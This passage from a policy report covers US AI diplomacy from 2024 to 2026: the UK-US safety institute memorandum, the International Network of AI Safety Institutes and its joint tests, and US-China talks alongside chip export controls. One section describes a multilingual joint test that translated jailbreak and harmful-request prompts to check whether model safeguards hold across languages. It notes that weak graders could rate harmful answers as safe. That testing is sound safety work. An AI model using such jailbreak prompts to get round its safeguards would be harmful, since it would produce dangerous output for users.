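The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists factors that agencies should consider, including the agreement's importance to relations with another country, whether it creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, and whether Congress or the public is interested in it. The British memorandum seems significant on the first and last of these. Raimondo said that it would further the "special relationship", and Donelan called it a "landmark moment". But it required no change to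 American law, and Commerce could argue that exchanging research methods was ordinary work for NIST.

The public record does not clearly show that Commerce and State followed these steps. Commerce's announcement and the British summary mention neither a review by State nor a report to Congress. The two departments may have talked privately, since Kelly said her institute was working closely with State. Under the amended act, State has reported at least one non-binding AI agreement, a multilateral understanding on military uses.

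The legal basis for the memorandum was probably the president's power under Article II of the Constitution to represent the country abroad. The Research Service found that State had cited this power for every non-binding agreement in its published reports up to July 2026. On this view, the US AISI did not need a statute to cooperate with a foreign institute. Courts have not fully settled how far the president's power over diplomacy extends, but they have had little reason to examine agreements that create no legal duties.

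The act also has a large exception for non-binding agreements that rely on the authority of the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. This exception became more relevant in June 2026, when Trump gave the NSA a leading role in testing models' cyber abilities. The NSA is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, so it could probably arrange joint tests with a British agency without reporting them to Congress under the act.

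### Senator Cruz's complaint

In a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland dated 21 November 2024, Ted Cruz complained that Congress had not received the British memorandum (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST. The international network of institutes had begun its first meeting in San Francisco the day before. FedScoop reported that Cruz released the letter in early December.

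Cruz argued that the Biden administration was tying American AI policy to European governments' plans without clear direction from Congress. He thought this would lead to heavy regulation and censorship, and would help China overtake the United States. He also objected that Biden had not submitted the Council of Europe's AI convention to the Senate.

Cruz formally requested only the Justice Department's records on the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit research group, by 12 December. The Centre was holding a conference in San Francisco with the British institute, starting on the day the network's meeting ended. It had also commented on American AI policy and belonged to the US AISI's consortium, and the US institute's draft guidance on misuse cited its work several times. Cruz believed the Centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires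 people who try to influence American policy for a foreign principal to disclose what they do.

That act covers work for private foreign organisations as well as foreign governments, so Cruz did not have to prove that the British government controlled the Centre. But parts of his wider argument were wrong or exaggerated. He called the British institute a regulator, although it had no regulatory powers. He also expected the US AISI's misuse guidance to become a regulatory framework for companies, although it was a draft of voluntary guidelines.

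Cruz's point about Congress not seeing the memorandum was stronger, but the foreign agents law could not fix that, though the Case-Zablocki Act might have. Under the amended act, the chair or senior opposition member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee can bring a non-binding agreement under the reporting rules by writing to the Secretary of State, even if the agency thought the agreement insignificant. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee did this in April 2025 to get the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. Cruz did not have this power through his position on the Commerce Committee, but a colleague who had it could have used it for him.

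The Justice Department does not appear to have answered Cruz publicly or taken action against the Centre. Garland left office two months after the letter. In February 2025 his successor, Pam Bondi, limited criminal cases under the foreign agents law to conduct resembling traditional spying, which made a prosecution very unlikely. Cruz had more influence over the institute itself, because he became chairman of the Commerce Committee in January 2025.

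### Which agreements remain in 2026

None of the institute's 2024 arrangements was legally binding, so lawyers would not say that any of them was ever "in force." Their practical effect depends on whether governments still act on them.

| Partner | Arrangement in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Memorandum of understanding | Apparently still in effect; a 2025 deal also covers the institutes |
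| European Union | Technical dialogue | No sign of recent meetings |
| Japan | Leaders' promise of cooperation | Included in a technology deal of October 2025 |
| Singapore | Shared principles and planned cooperation | No public sign that either side has ended it |
| South Korea | No separate agreement found | Included in a technology deal of October 2025 |
| Canada | No separate agreement found | No separate agreement found |

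Neither the American nor the British government has announced an end to the 2024 memorandum. Trump and Britain's then prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed a broader Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025). It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology.

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* includes a clause on the two institutes, which by then had become CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. They were to improve measurement methods, study the most advanced models and exchange staff to promote "secure AI innovation". This memorandum is non-binding and is not meant to affect existing agreements between the two countries, so the 2024 memorandum could continue alongside it.

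The new deal was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate economic agreement. In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Britain had to make progress in the trade talks first. American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*.

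Talks restarted in February 2026, beginning with nuclear energy (CNA, *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*). By late October the deal was still only partly revived. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) identified Britain's online safety rules and its 2% tax on some digital companies' revenues as remaining obstacles.

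In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

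Anthropic did not give the British institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some American organisations. The institute had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Trump administration then dropped its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (12 October 2026). Companies can again share models with the British before release, but they can still refuse.

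### Whether scientists or diplomats should lead

The main argument for letting Commerce lead agreements like the British one is that it had the experts. It is easier for governments to agree that powerful models need testing than to decide how many attempts a model should get at a task, which software tools it can use and how much help the testers should give it. Any of these choices can change the result, and few diplomats have the training to make them. Common methods also help companies by making conflicting demands from different governments less likely.

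State could reply that scientists can contribute to the talks without leading them. American diplomats have often included weapons experts in their delegations when negotiating arms control treaties. Common tests also don't settle whether a company should be allowed to release a model, which is a question for political negotiations.

Another argument for State is authority. The US AISI had a budget of $10 million and no responsibility for trade, intelligence or alliances, so it was badly placed to judge what the United States should ask for in return for its help. It also couldn't promise how the rest of the government would behave. The White House's request in September 2026 showed the danger for foreign partners, since good relations between the two institutes did not protect Britain's access to American models.

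Commerce had reasonable answers to this in 2024. A cabinet secretary signed the British memorandum, and she could consult State or the NSC first. The memorandum also committed the two sides to so little that there were few wider interests to weigh. Involving those interests can also delay work on AI. The 2025 deal combined AI testing with nuclear energy and trade, so a dispute about food rules and taxes could hold up all of it. State's involvement would not necessarily have protected British access either, because the White House can overrule State as easily as Commerce.

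Commerce has the better case on test methods, where the choices are technical and either side can withdraw with few consequences, but State has the better case on who may see an unreleased model and what a foreign regulator may do with the test results. The 2024 memorandum left most of those questions open. When access came into dispute in 2026, the White House dealt with it directly.

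## The International Network of AI Safety Institutes

Besides its arrangements with individual governments, the US AISI helped found a group of ten similar bodies, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Commerce announced the plan in May 2024, and Commerce and State hosted the first meeting in San Francisco that November. The members compared test methods, ran joint tests and agreed on general principles, but each kept full control of its own decisions. The Network still exists under a new name, and Britain now coordinates it.

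### The Seoul Statement

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union expressed a "shared ambition" to develop a network that would speed up the science of AI safety. The signatories of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU.

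The leaders listed optional steps, such as sharing information about models' abilities and risks, monitoring accidents and other harms, writing tests together, and setting up shared technical resources. They did not settle who would run the network, how often it would meet, or who would pay for it.

Raimondo said the same day that Commerce and the US AISI would help launch the network, and that the institute would invite its counterparts to the San Francisco area later in the year. She wanted the rules for AI to come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The UK government gave Britain more of the credit in its own announcement, describing the other institutes as similar to the one it had launched first.

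### The ten members

In September, Raimondo and Blinken announced the date of the meeting and the network's initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The list of members left out Germany and Italy, which had signed the Seoul Statement, and added Kenya, which had not. Neither American department explained the changes. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), each member would send experts from its safety institute or an equivalent government-backed scientific office. Germany and Italy had not announced safety institutes, but this can't fully explain their absence, because CSIS found that Kenya and Australia, both members, had not clearly said whether they would create one.

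The EU's AI Office could speak for Germany and Italy to some extent, since it represents all 27 EU countries. France also had its own seat, perhaps because two of its public research bodies had announced in May a programme to evaluate general-purpose models.

Kenya was the only African member and the only developing country. Without it, the Network would have struggled to claim that it was working for countries "at all stages of development", as its members later put it. Kenya had good relations with Washington, where its president made a state visit in the same week as the Seoul summit. It could also help test models in Swahili, in which they performed much worse than in English.

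China had joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but did not sign the Seoul Statement. In AP's *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, Raimondo said she was still working out which other scientists might come. She thought every country should be able to agree to prevent the use of AI in nuclear weapons or bioterrorism. Scientists from some governments outside the Network were due to attend, but Commerce did not name their countries. The United States discussed AI risks with China separately.

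Leaving China out probably made the Network's technical talks easier, because members could discuss weaknesses in models without helping a rival. But China was the main source of advanced models outside the United States, and any common test methods would not cover its developers.

### The San Francisco meeting

The members met on 20 and 21 November at the Presidio in San Francisco. Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier. He had promised to repeal Biden's 2023 order but had not said what he would do with the US AISI.

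Raimondo said that AI safety was in the interest of both parties. She warned of risks including unemployment and human extinction, but said her institute was not a regulator and did not want to stifle innovation. *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) quoted Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, who saw no reason to expect "a 180" in the institute's work. West was partly right, since the institute kept testing models under Trump, but its international role shrank.

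The meeting had three tracks, on AI-generated content, testing models, and assessing risks. AI developers, academics and campaign groups joined parts of it.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the Network, and her department's institute became its first chair, helped lead its first joint test and published guidance on AI-generated content for the meeting. Commerce also used the meeting to announce TRAINS, its testing taskforce with other American agencies.

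State's contribution is much harder to identify. It co-hosted the meeting, and Blinken called the Network a "cornerstone" of efforts to strengthen cooperation on AI safety. But neither the September announcement nor the U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet on the meeting lists a separate task for State. State may have helped with invitations and contacts with foreign governments, as it often does for international meetings. The two departments did not disclose who chose the members, who negotiated the joint documents or how they divided the cost.

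Other governments also did some of the drafting. The EU's AI Office and Britain coordinated the Network's statement on risk assessment, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024).

### The mission statement and the first chair

In its mission statement of 21 November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" and the Network as a forum for their expertise. They chose four areas for cooperation:

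- **Research:** studying the risks and abilities of advanced AI systems and sharing the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** developing common good practice, which might include joint tests and sharing the results of national ones.
- **Guidance:** finding shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- **Inclusion:** sharing information and technical tools with countries in every region, so that more people could take part in the science.

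The phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" appears in all four, so a member could withhold a result without breaking its commitments. Some of this caution was necessary because the institutes held companies' secrets and could not always legally share them.

The US AISI became the network's first chair, but the mission statement did not mention a chair. In San Francisco, the members still had to discuss governance, structure and when to meet. Before the meeting, CSIS had described the default arrangement as a group of equals who acted by consensus or chose which projects to join. It wanted the United States to lead, but thought the country should earn the position by contributing more money and staff than others, which would have been difficult on the institute's small budget.

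### The first joint test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the Network's first joint test in October and November 2024. They used Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published, so each team could test it without asking a company for special access. Their staff met weekly and recorded their choices.

The teams tested three subjects, none of them a dangerous ability. The first was general academic knowledge, measured with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The second was "hallucination", when a model gives a realistic but false answer. For this they used SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about written passages, including some that cannot be answered from the passage. The third was ability in different languages, measured with MMMLU, a set of questions in fourteen languages.

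The members used the first two tests to find out whether separate teams would get the same result, although they knew the tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. The table gives the scores from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
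| SQuAD2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| MMMLU | Not run | Not run | Run, but no scores in the report |

On the mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but their first scores differed by 6.5 percentage points. They shared their code and read the model's answers together to find out why.

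The difference came from two settings, the limit on how much the model could write and the way the software extracted the final answer. A model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning is correct. Once the teams matched their settings, the Singaporean score rose to within 0.2 points of the American one.

The reading test showed a different problem, because here the teams varied their methods on purpose. They reported an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model includes):

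F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model must do well on both to get a high score. The British and Singaporean teams both gave simple instructions, and the Singaporean team added four examples. The American team gave no examples, but it wrote more detailed instructions, spent extra time improving them and had the model reason before answering. Its score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's, but because it changed several things at once, the result does not show which change helped most.

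Both approaches to the reading test were reasonable. Simple instructions may show how a model performs for an ordinary user, while careful ones show more of what it can do. But if a regulator required a score of 80, the same model would pass in the United States and fail in Britain and Singapore. The institutes suggested reporting a range of scores from different methods and agreeing on methods before testing.

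Only the American team ran the language test. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, which have less text available for training. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the team gave the worked examples in English for every language. Members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, which was a good practical reason to have an international network.

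### The research funding

The hosts also announced commitments of "more than $11 million" from three governments and three private funders for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse material.

| Funder | Commitment in US dollars |
|---|---|
| United States, through USAID | $3.8 million for one fiscal year |
| Australia's national science agency | $1.42 million a year |
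| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| AI Safety Fund, supported by AI developers and philanthropists | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

These amounts total $11.27 million with one year of South Korea's four-year commitment, or $16.67 million with all four. The headline figure was therefore based on a conservative count of South Korea's contribution.

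It was less cautious about the American one. The $3.8 million was to help USAID's partner countries build skills, do research and use AI responsibly, and research on AI-generated content was only part of this. Without the American money, the one-year total is $7.47 million. The fact sheet on the meeting lists no research money from Commerce or State, although they were the hosts.

The Network controlled none of these funds. The American commitment was the least secure, because Trump froze most foreign aid two months later and then closed USAID. It is unclear how much of the $3.8 million the agency had spent by then.

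### Six criteria for assessing risk

In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), the members agreed that a risk assessment should be:

1. **Actionable.** It should help people decide what to do, for example by comparing a risk with a limit that they set beforehand.
2. **Transparent.** Assessors should publish their methods and results as far as possible, while protecting sensitive information.
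3. **Comprehensive.** It should use several methods and consider real harms, including the effects of many people using a system. It should also consider how AI might help with other risks.
4. **Multistakeholder.** Companies, academics, campaign groups and people whom the system may affect should have a say.
5. **Iterative.** Assessors should repeat the work during development, before release and afterwards.
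6. **Reproducible.** Other evaluators should be able to repeat the assessment and check it.

The first criterion was potentially the most important, because the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that autumn had no agreed threshold for delaying a release. The joint statement recommended that assessors consider such thresholds but did not set any.

Some of the criteria can also conflict. For example, a biologist who wants to reproduce a test of whether a model can help make a weapon may need questions that are too dangerous to publish. The members recognised this in general terms and left the decision to the assessor.

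The criteria were non-binding recommendations, and the statement provided for no inspections or penalties. It also allowed members to "retain flexibility" in how they conducted, applied and adapted risk assessments. Most institutes had no power to impose the criteria on companies, and the EU AI Office's powers came from a separate law. The criteria could still affect practice if an institute used them in its own tests or a regulator copied them.

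### Common measures and their limits

Some of the Network's members regulated AI and others did not, so they were unlikely to agree on the same rules. Common ways to measure AI systems were a more realistic aim. Under the G7 code of conduct, for instance, systems should be "robust" and "trustworthy", but the code gives no technical definition of either word. CSIS argued that the Network could supply the definitions, leaving each country to choose how much robustness to require.

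Like NIST's plan for shared standards, this would spare developers from running different tests for different countries. Governments could also save money by sharing research.

Working with the EU's AI Office on test methods also gave American officials some chance to influence what it asked of American companies, though the EU could ignore their advice. The office had until May 2025 to develop a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, most of which came from those companies. Microsoft, which would itself benefit from compatible requirements, gave CSIS financial support for its paper.

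American policy might also have become less voluntary. Raimondo told AP in September 2024 that voluntary testing was the right model, but that the country would probably need to "move beyond" it and that Congress should act. If Congress had acted, American regulators would have needed agreed measures too.

CSIS also identified several difficulties, including the members' unequal capacity. Most established institutes had 20 to 30 staff and budgets close to the US institute's, but Britain's budget was far larger. The EU expected to have about 50 people in its AI safety unit. Only three of the ten members ran the first joint test.

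CSIS suggested that the strongest institutes take on more of the work and get more say in return. This would be efficient, but it would give countries like Kenya less influence over how institutes test products their citizens use. Hong Yuen Poon, a Singaporean official at the San Francisco meeting, called for a "helping-one-another mindset" towards developing countries that lacked the resources to study AI safety.

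Membership was another difficulty. CSIS thought the Network should eventually admit more countries, but perhaps only those with enough expertise to contribute. A small group can make decisions faster, and some tests are too sensitive to share widely. But Kenya, the member that did most to broaden the group, might not have met a strict expertise requirement in 2024. The Network had the same ten members in July 2026.

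The Network also risked repeating other organisations' work. The G7, the OECD, the UN and the International Organization for Standardization all had projects on AI, and they relied on the same few government experts. CSIS proposed that the Network give the others technical help, since diplomats staffed many of those projects and often could not design a test themselves.

By July 2026, the UN also had a scientific panel on AI, with 40 researchers. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, praised the Network as one of the most tangible results of the international AI summits. But Finlay thought the Network should work with the UN panel so that more countries could help decide what to measure.

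### The Paris summit and the second joint test

The Network planned to present its next results at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. When France's AI minister, Clara Chappaz, visited San Francisco in November 2024, reporters asked her what would happen if the United States pulled out of the summit. She replied that everyone would be invited, according to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024).

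The United States chaired the Network, but Vice President JD Vance's delegation to the Paris AI summit included no technical staff from the US AISI, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). The directors of the other institutes met anyway and discussed who should be the next chair.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second joint test, which addressed safety more directly than the first because it examined whether models' safeguards worked equally well in different languages. Members translated questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks into ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu, and produced 6,000 new prompts, which they gave to Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

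Another AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades. The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, except on some subjects such as privacy. But the reviewers disagreed with the grades in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A grader that handles Farsi poorly could mark a harmful answer as safe. The reviewers' judgements were also imperfect, because some languages had few reviewers and people interpreted the grading instructions differently.

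Britain led a separate test of Mistral Large's hacking ability. It ran 40 tasks ten times each in two languages, 800 attempts in all, and also used 13,000 prompts from a French test. This time the members agreed on their method at the start and all used the same British software, Inspect, so they spent much less time than in November finding out why their results differed.

The United States had only a small part in these tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) mentions American input on the hacking test but not on the language test. The full report on the language test, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), lists the other nine members as participants, but not the United States.

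### From American to British leadership

Elizabeth Kelly resigned as director of the US AISI after Trump took office. The United States formally kept the position of Network chair, but nobody replaced her in it for months.

The directors met again in Vancouver in July 2025, alongside a major conference on machine learning. They elected Oliver Ilott, director of the British institute, as the next chair for a term due to start in November, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. American officials attended. The list of attendees published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) does not include Kenya.

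The Network also published its third joint test, on AI agents, in Vancouver. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). As before, all members except the United States took part. Australia and Canada led work on a research agenda for AI-generated content, one of the main American interests at the first meeting.

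The directors disagreed about the Network's name. That year, the Americans had replaced "safety" with "standards" in their own institute's name, and the British had replaced it with "security". Each proposed its new word for the Network, but Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep "safety", and the proposal failed. The head of the South Korean institute said the members had still agreed to continue their research together (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*).

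They settled the question at their next meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, by renaming the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which avoids all three disputed words. Britain took over as "Network Coordinator", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The title of coordinator seems to have replaced that of chair.

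The new name fitted the members' work, since their joint tests had mostly concerned methods of measurement. It also made the Network easier for the Trump administration to support. But outsiders could no longer tell from it that the measurements were meant to prevent harm. After San Diego, the members themselves listed as an open question whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

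### The Network in 2026

The members agreed on more in San Diego than they had in Seoul a year and a half earlier. They thought evaluators should state the purpose of a test in advance, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, estimate the uncertainty in their results, and check the records for mistakes. They still disagreed about how flexible a standard report form should be.

In July 2026 the network's members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance on good practice. It explains to independent evaluators how to choose a test, make results comparable, get the best performance from a model, and keep useful records. Much of it covers problems that the American, British and Singaporean teams found in 2024, such as differences in settings and in how answers were scored. The members plan to write more guidance, particularly on agents.

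The guidance is also the clearest sign of continuing American influence. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance builds on a NIST publication about evaluating AI, and it still lists the United States as a member of the Network. But the other new papers it describes came from Singapore, Canada and France. The United States once led the Network but is now one of its less visible members, although most of the companies whose models the institutes want to test are American.

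Membership in the Network did not guarantee access to new AI models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute, the Network's coordinator. The administration dropped the request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* presents the change as a sign of a softer American position on international safety work.

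Some members now want to go further than the Network's voluntary methods. In autumn 2026 the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission were among the signatories of a call for compulsory testing before release and common international standards. The United States and China did not sign, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. On 28 October, Wong suggested starting with a trial system for reporting AI accidents and near misses. In the Seoul Statement, more than two years earlier, governments had listed monitoring such incidents as a possible step.

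## Talks with China and controls on chip exports

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and State led the American delegation, and Commerce also sent officials. The talks ended without an agreement, and China protested against American technology restrictions, which included Commerce's controls on chip exports. Six months later, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A new dialogue on AI began in 2026 under the Treasury.

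American officials organised the talks with China differently from their work with allies. Security and foreign policy officials handled them and discussed general approaches to risk instead of testing models together, probably because test results that the US AISI could share with Britain might have helped a rival. China was also outside the international network of AI safety institutes.

### The Geneva talks

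The talks followed a summit between Biden and Xi in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, where both presidents recognised a need to address the risks of advanced AI. Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, led the American delegation with Seth Center, State's acting special envoy. The White House did not name the Commerce officials who went with them, so it is unclear whether they came from NIST, which tests models, or BIS, which controls exports.

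China sent officials from six bodies: the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led them. The Americans had chosen two officials who worked on technology. Beijing's choice of the diplomat responsible for relations with the United States may mean that it saw the meeting mainly as part of that relationship, although four of its six bodies dealt with technology or the economy.

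Each government published its own account. Yang's department posted the Chinese account on the social media service WeChat, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Aims for AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems that help rich and poor countries | Beneficial, safe and fair technology that puts people first |
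| International rules | Continue to build a global consensus | Give the United Nations the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents had agreed |

Neither government mentioned the other's complaint, and the White House did not explain what misuse it meant. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, described two possible concerns: China's use of AI in surveillance, and American lawmakers' fear that AI could support political disinformation with faked images and recordings.

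The disagreement over the United Nations was partly about influence. The United States had led its own AI resolution through the General Assembly two months earlier, so it did not object to discussing AI there. But if the UN led on international rules, groups that don't include China, such as the G7, would have less influence.

Both governments had kept expectations low. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, called the meeting a precedent for later talks and a positive sign given how tense relations were. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

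### What Commerce restricted

BIS began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It also restricted the machines and technical help Chinese factories would need to make such chips. American officials feared that China would use the chips to design weapons, plan military operations and improve its surveillance. Companies could apply for a licence, but BIS normally refused licences for the most powerful chips.

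The first rule covered chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by designing the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections, which it could legally sell to China. In October 2023 BIS removed the connection speed from the rule and relied mainly on a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

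The A100 can perform 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The A800 computed at the same speed, so it was now over the limit too. BIS added a second test, based on performance relative to chip size, to stop companies from getting round the limit by combining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 and was still legal to sell to China without a licence when the delegations met in Geneva.

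More restrictions seemed likely at the time. RSIS noted a report that Washington might extend the controls from chips to AI software. Commerce did this in January 2025 with a rule covering the weights of some of the most advanced models, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Trump later relaxed some of the chip controls. In January 2026 Commerce agreed to consider licences for certain advanced chips case by case, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. By November the best chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which scores nearly 16,000, more than three times the 2023 limit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the companies had ordered few H200s, and he thought China was trying to build its own supply.

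### How four departments decide on a licence

BIS issues the licences, but State, Defense and Energy help to decide who gets one. President Bill Clinton set out the procedure in an executive order in 1995:

1. A company applies to BIS, which normally has nine days to send the application to the other three departments.
2. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal.
3. If they disagree, officials from all four discuss the case in a committee, and its chair, who comes from Commerce, decides.
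4. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries and then to a board of cabinet secretaries. Both decide by majority vote.
5. A department that loses at the board can appeal to the president.

Defense looked mainly at military uses, Energy at nuclear weapons, and State at the effects on foreign policy. State had stronger rights over chip exports than over AI standards because it could appeal Commerce's decisions, though the other departments could outvote it.

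The procedure covers individual licences. Commerce writes the general rules after consulting the other departments, and the White House can take a close interest in rules as important as those on AI chips.

Commerce's controls affected talks that State helped to lead because China was negotiating with the American government as a whole and State had a part in the licensing system. Center therefore could not treat the controls as Commerce's responsibility alone, but he had no power to relax them. American officials told reporters before the meeting that their technology policies were not open to negotiation, so the Chinese delegation could protest the policies but had little chance of changing them.

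### Safety talks alongside export controls

Supporters of both policies can argue that they address different problems. Export controls are meant to slow China's progress in militarily useful technology, and safety talks to prevent accidents and misunderstandings that would hurt both countries. A government trying to stay ahead of a rival may still need to know whether a cyberattack came from that rival's army or from an AI system that nobody controlled. During the Cold War, the United States negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union while restricting computer exports to it.

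Talks can also help the United States compete. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that safety talks give Washington useful information about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. But if Chinese officials think Washington will use what it learns to choose its next restrictions, they will probably avoid discussing their most capable systems, where an exchange about safety would be most useful.

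Critics of the controls think they damage trust more directly. After the Geneva meeting, Chinese experts argued that the United States had to give up its "technological protectionism" for the two countries to find common solutions (Global Times, *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, 2024). Some other governments share this suspicion. In September 2026, Pakistan warned the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). A limit on computing power, for example, could make AI safer but would also benefit whichever country was already ahead.

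One practical answer is to discuss the subjects in separate meetings. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested in May 2026 that this could create a better atmosphere for AI talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. RSIS was more doubtful because it thought nobody could fully separate AI talks from the wider US-China relationship.

So far, the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. They met in Geneva 19 months after the first chip rule. In November 2026 Commerce tightened its controls again three days before Trump and Xi met, and the meeting went ahead. The two sides' agreements have been modest. The controls may be one reason, but the agreements might have been just as modest without them, since both countries think AI will affect their military and economic power. Chris McGuire, a former NSC official,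 thought China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which would make it reluctant to accept limits.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. They also recognised the need to develop military AI carefully.

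The statement came from the presidents' meeting, not from the Geneva dialogue. The public record does not make clear how much their advisers and diplomats had negotiated beforehand. State had contributed earlier, however, when one of its officials publicly urged China in early May 2024 to match a commitment to human control that the United States had made in 2022. Later that month, RSIS recommended human control as a subject for future talks.

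The agreement was more impressive because China had suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. But it required little of either side, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The presidents did not provide for inspections or define human control. They left unclear, for example, whether it would count as human control if a president made the decision, but had only a few minutes to respond and was relying on an AI system's false report of an incoming attack.

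### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI. Bessent announced that the two countries would work on a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminal and terrorist groups.

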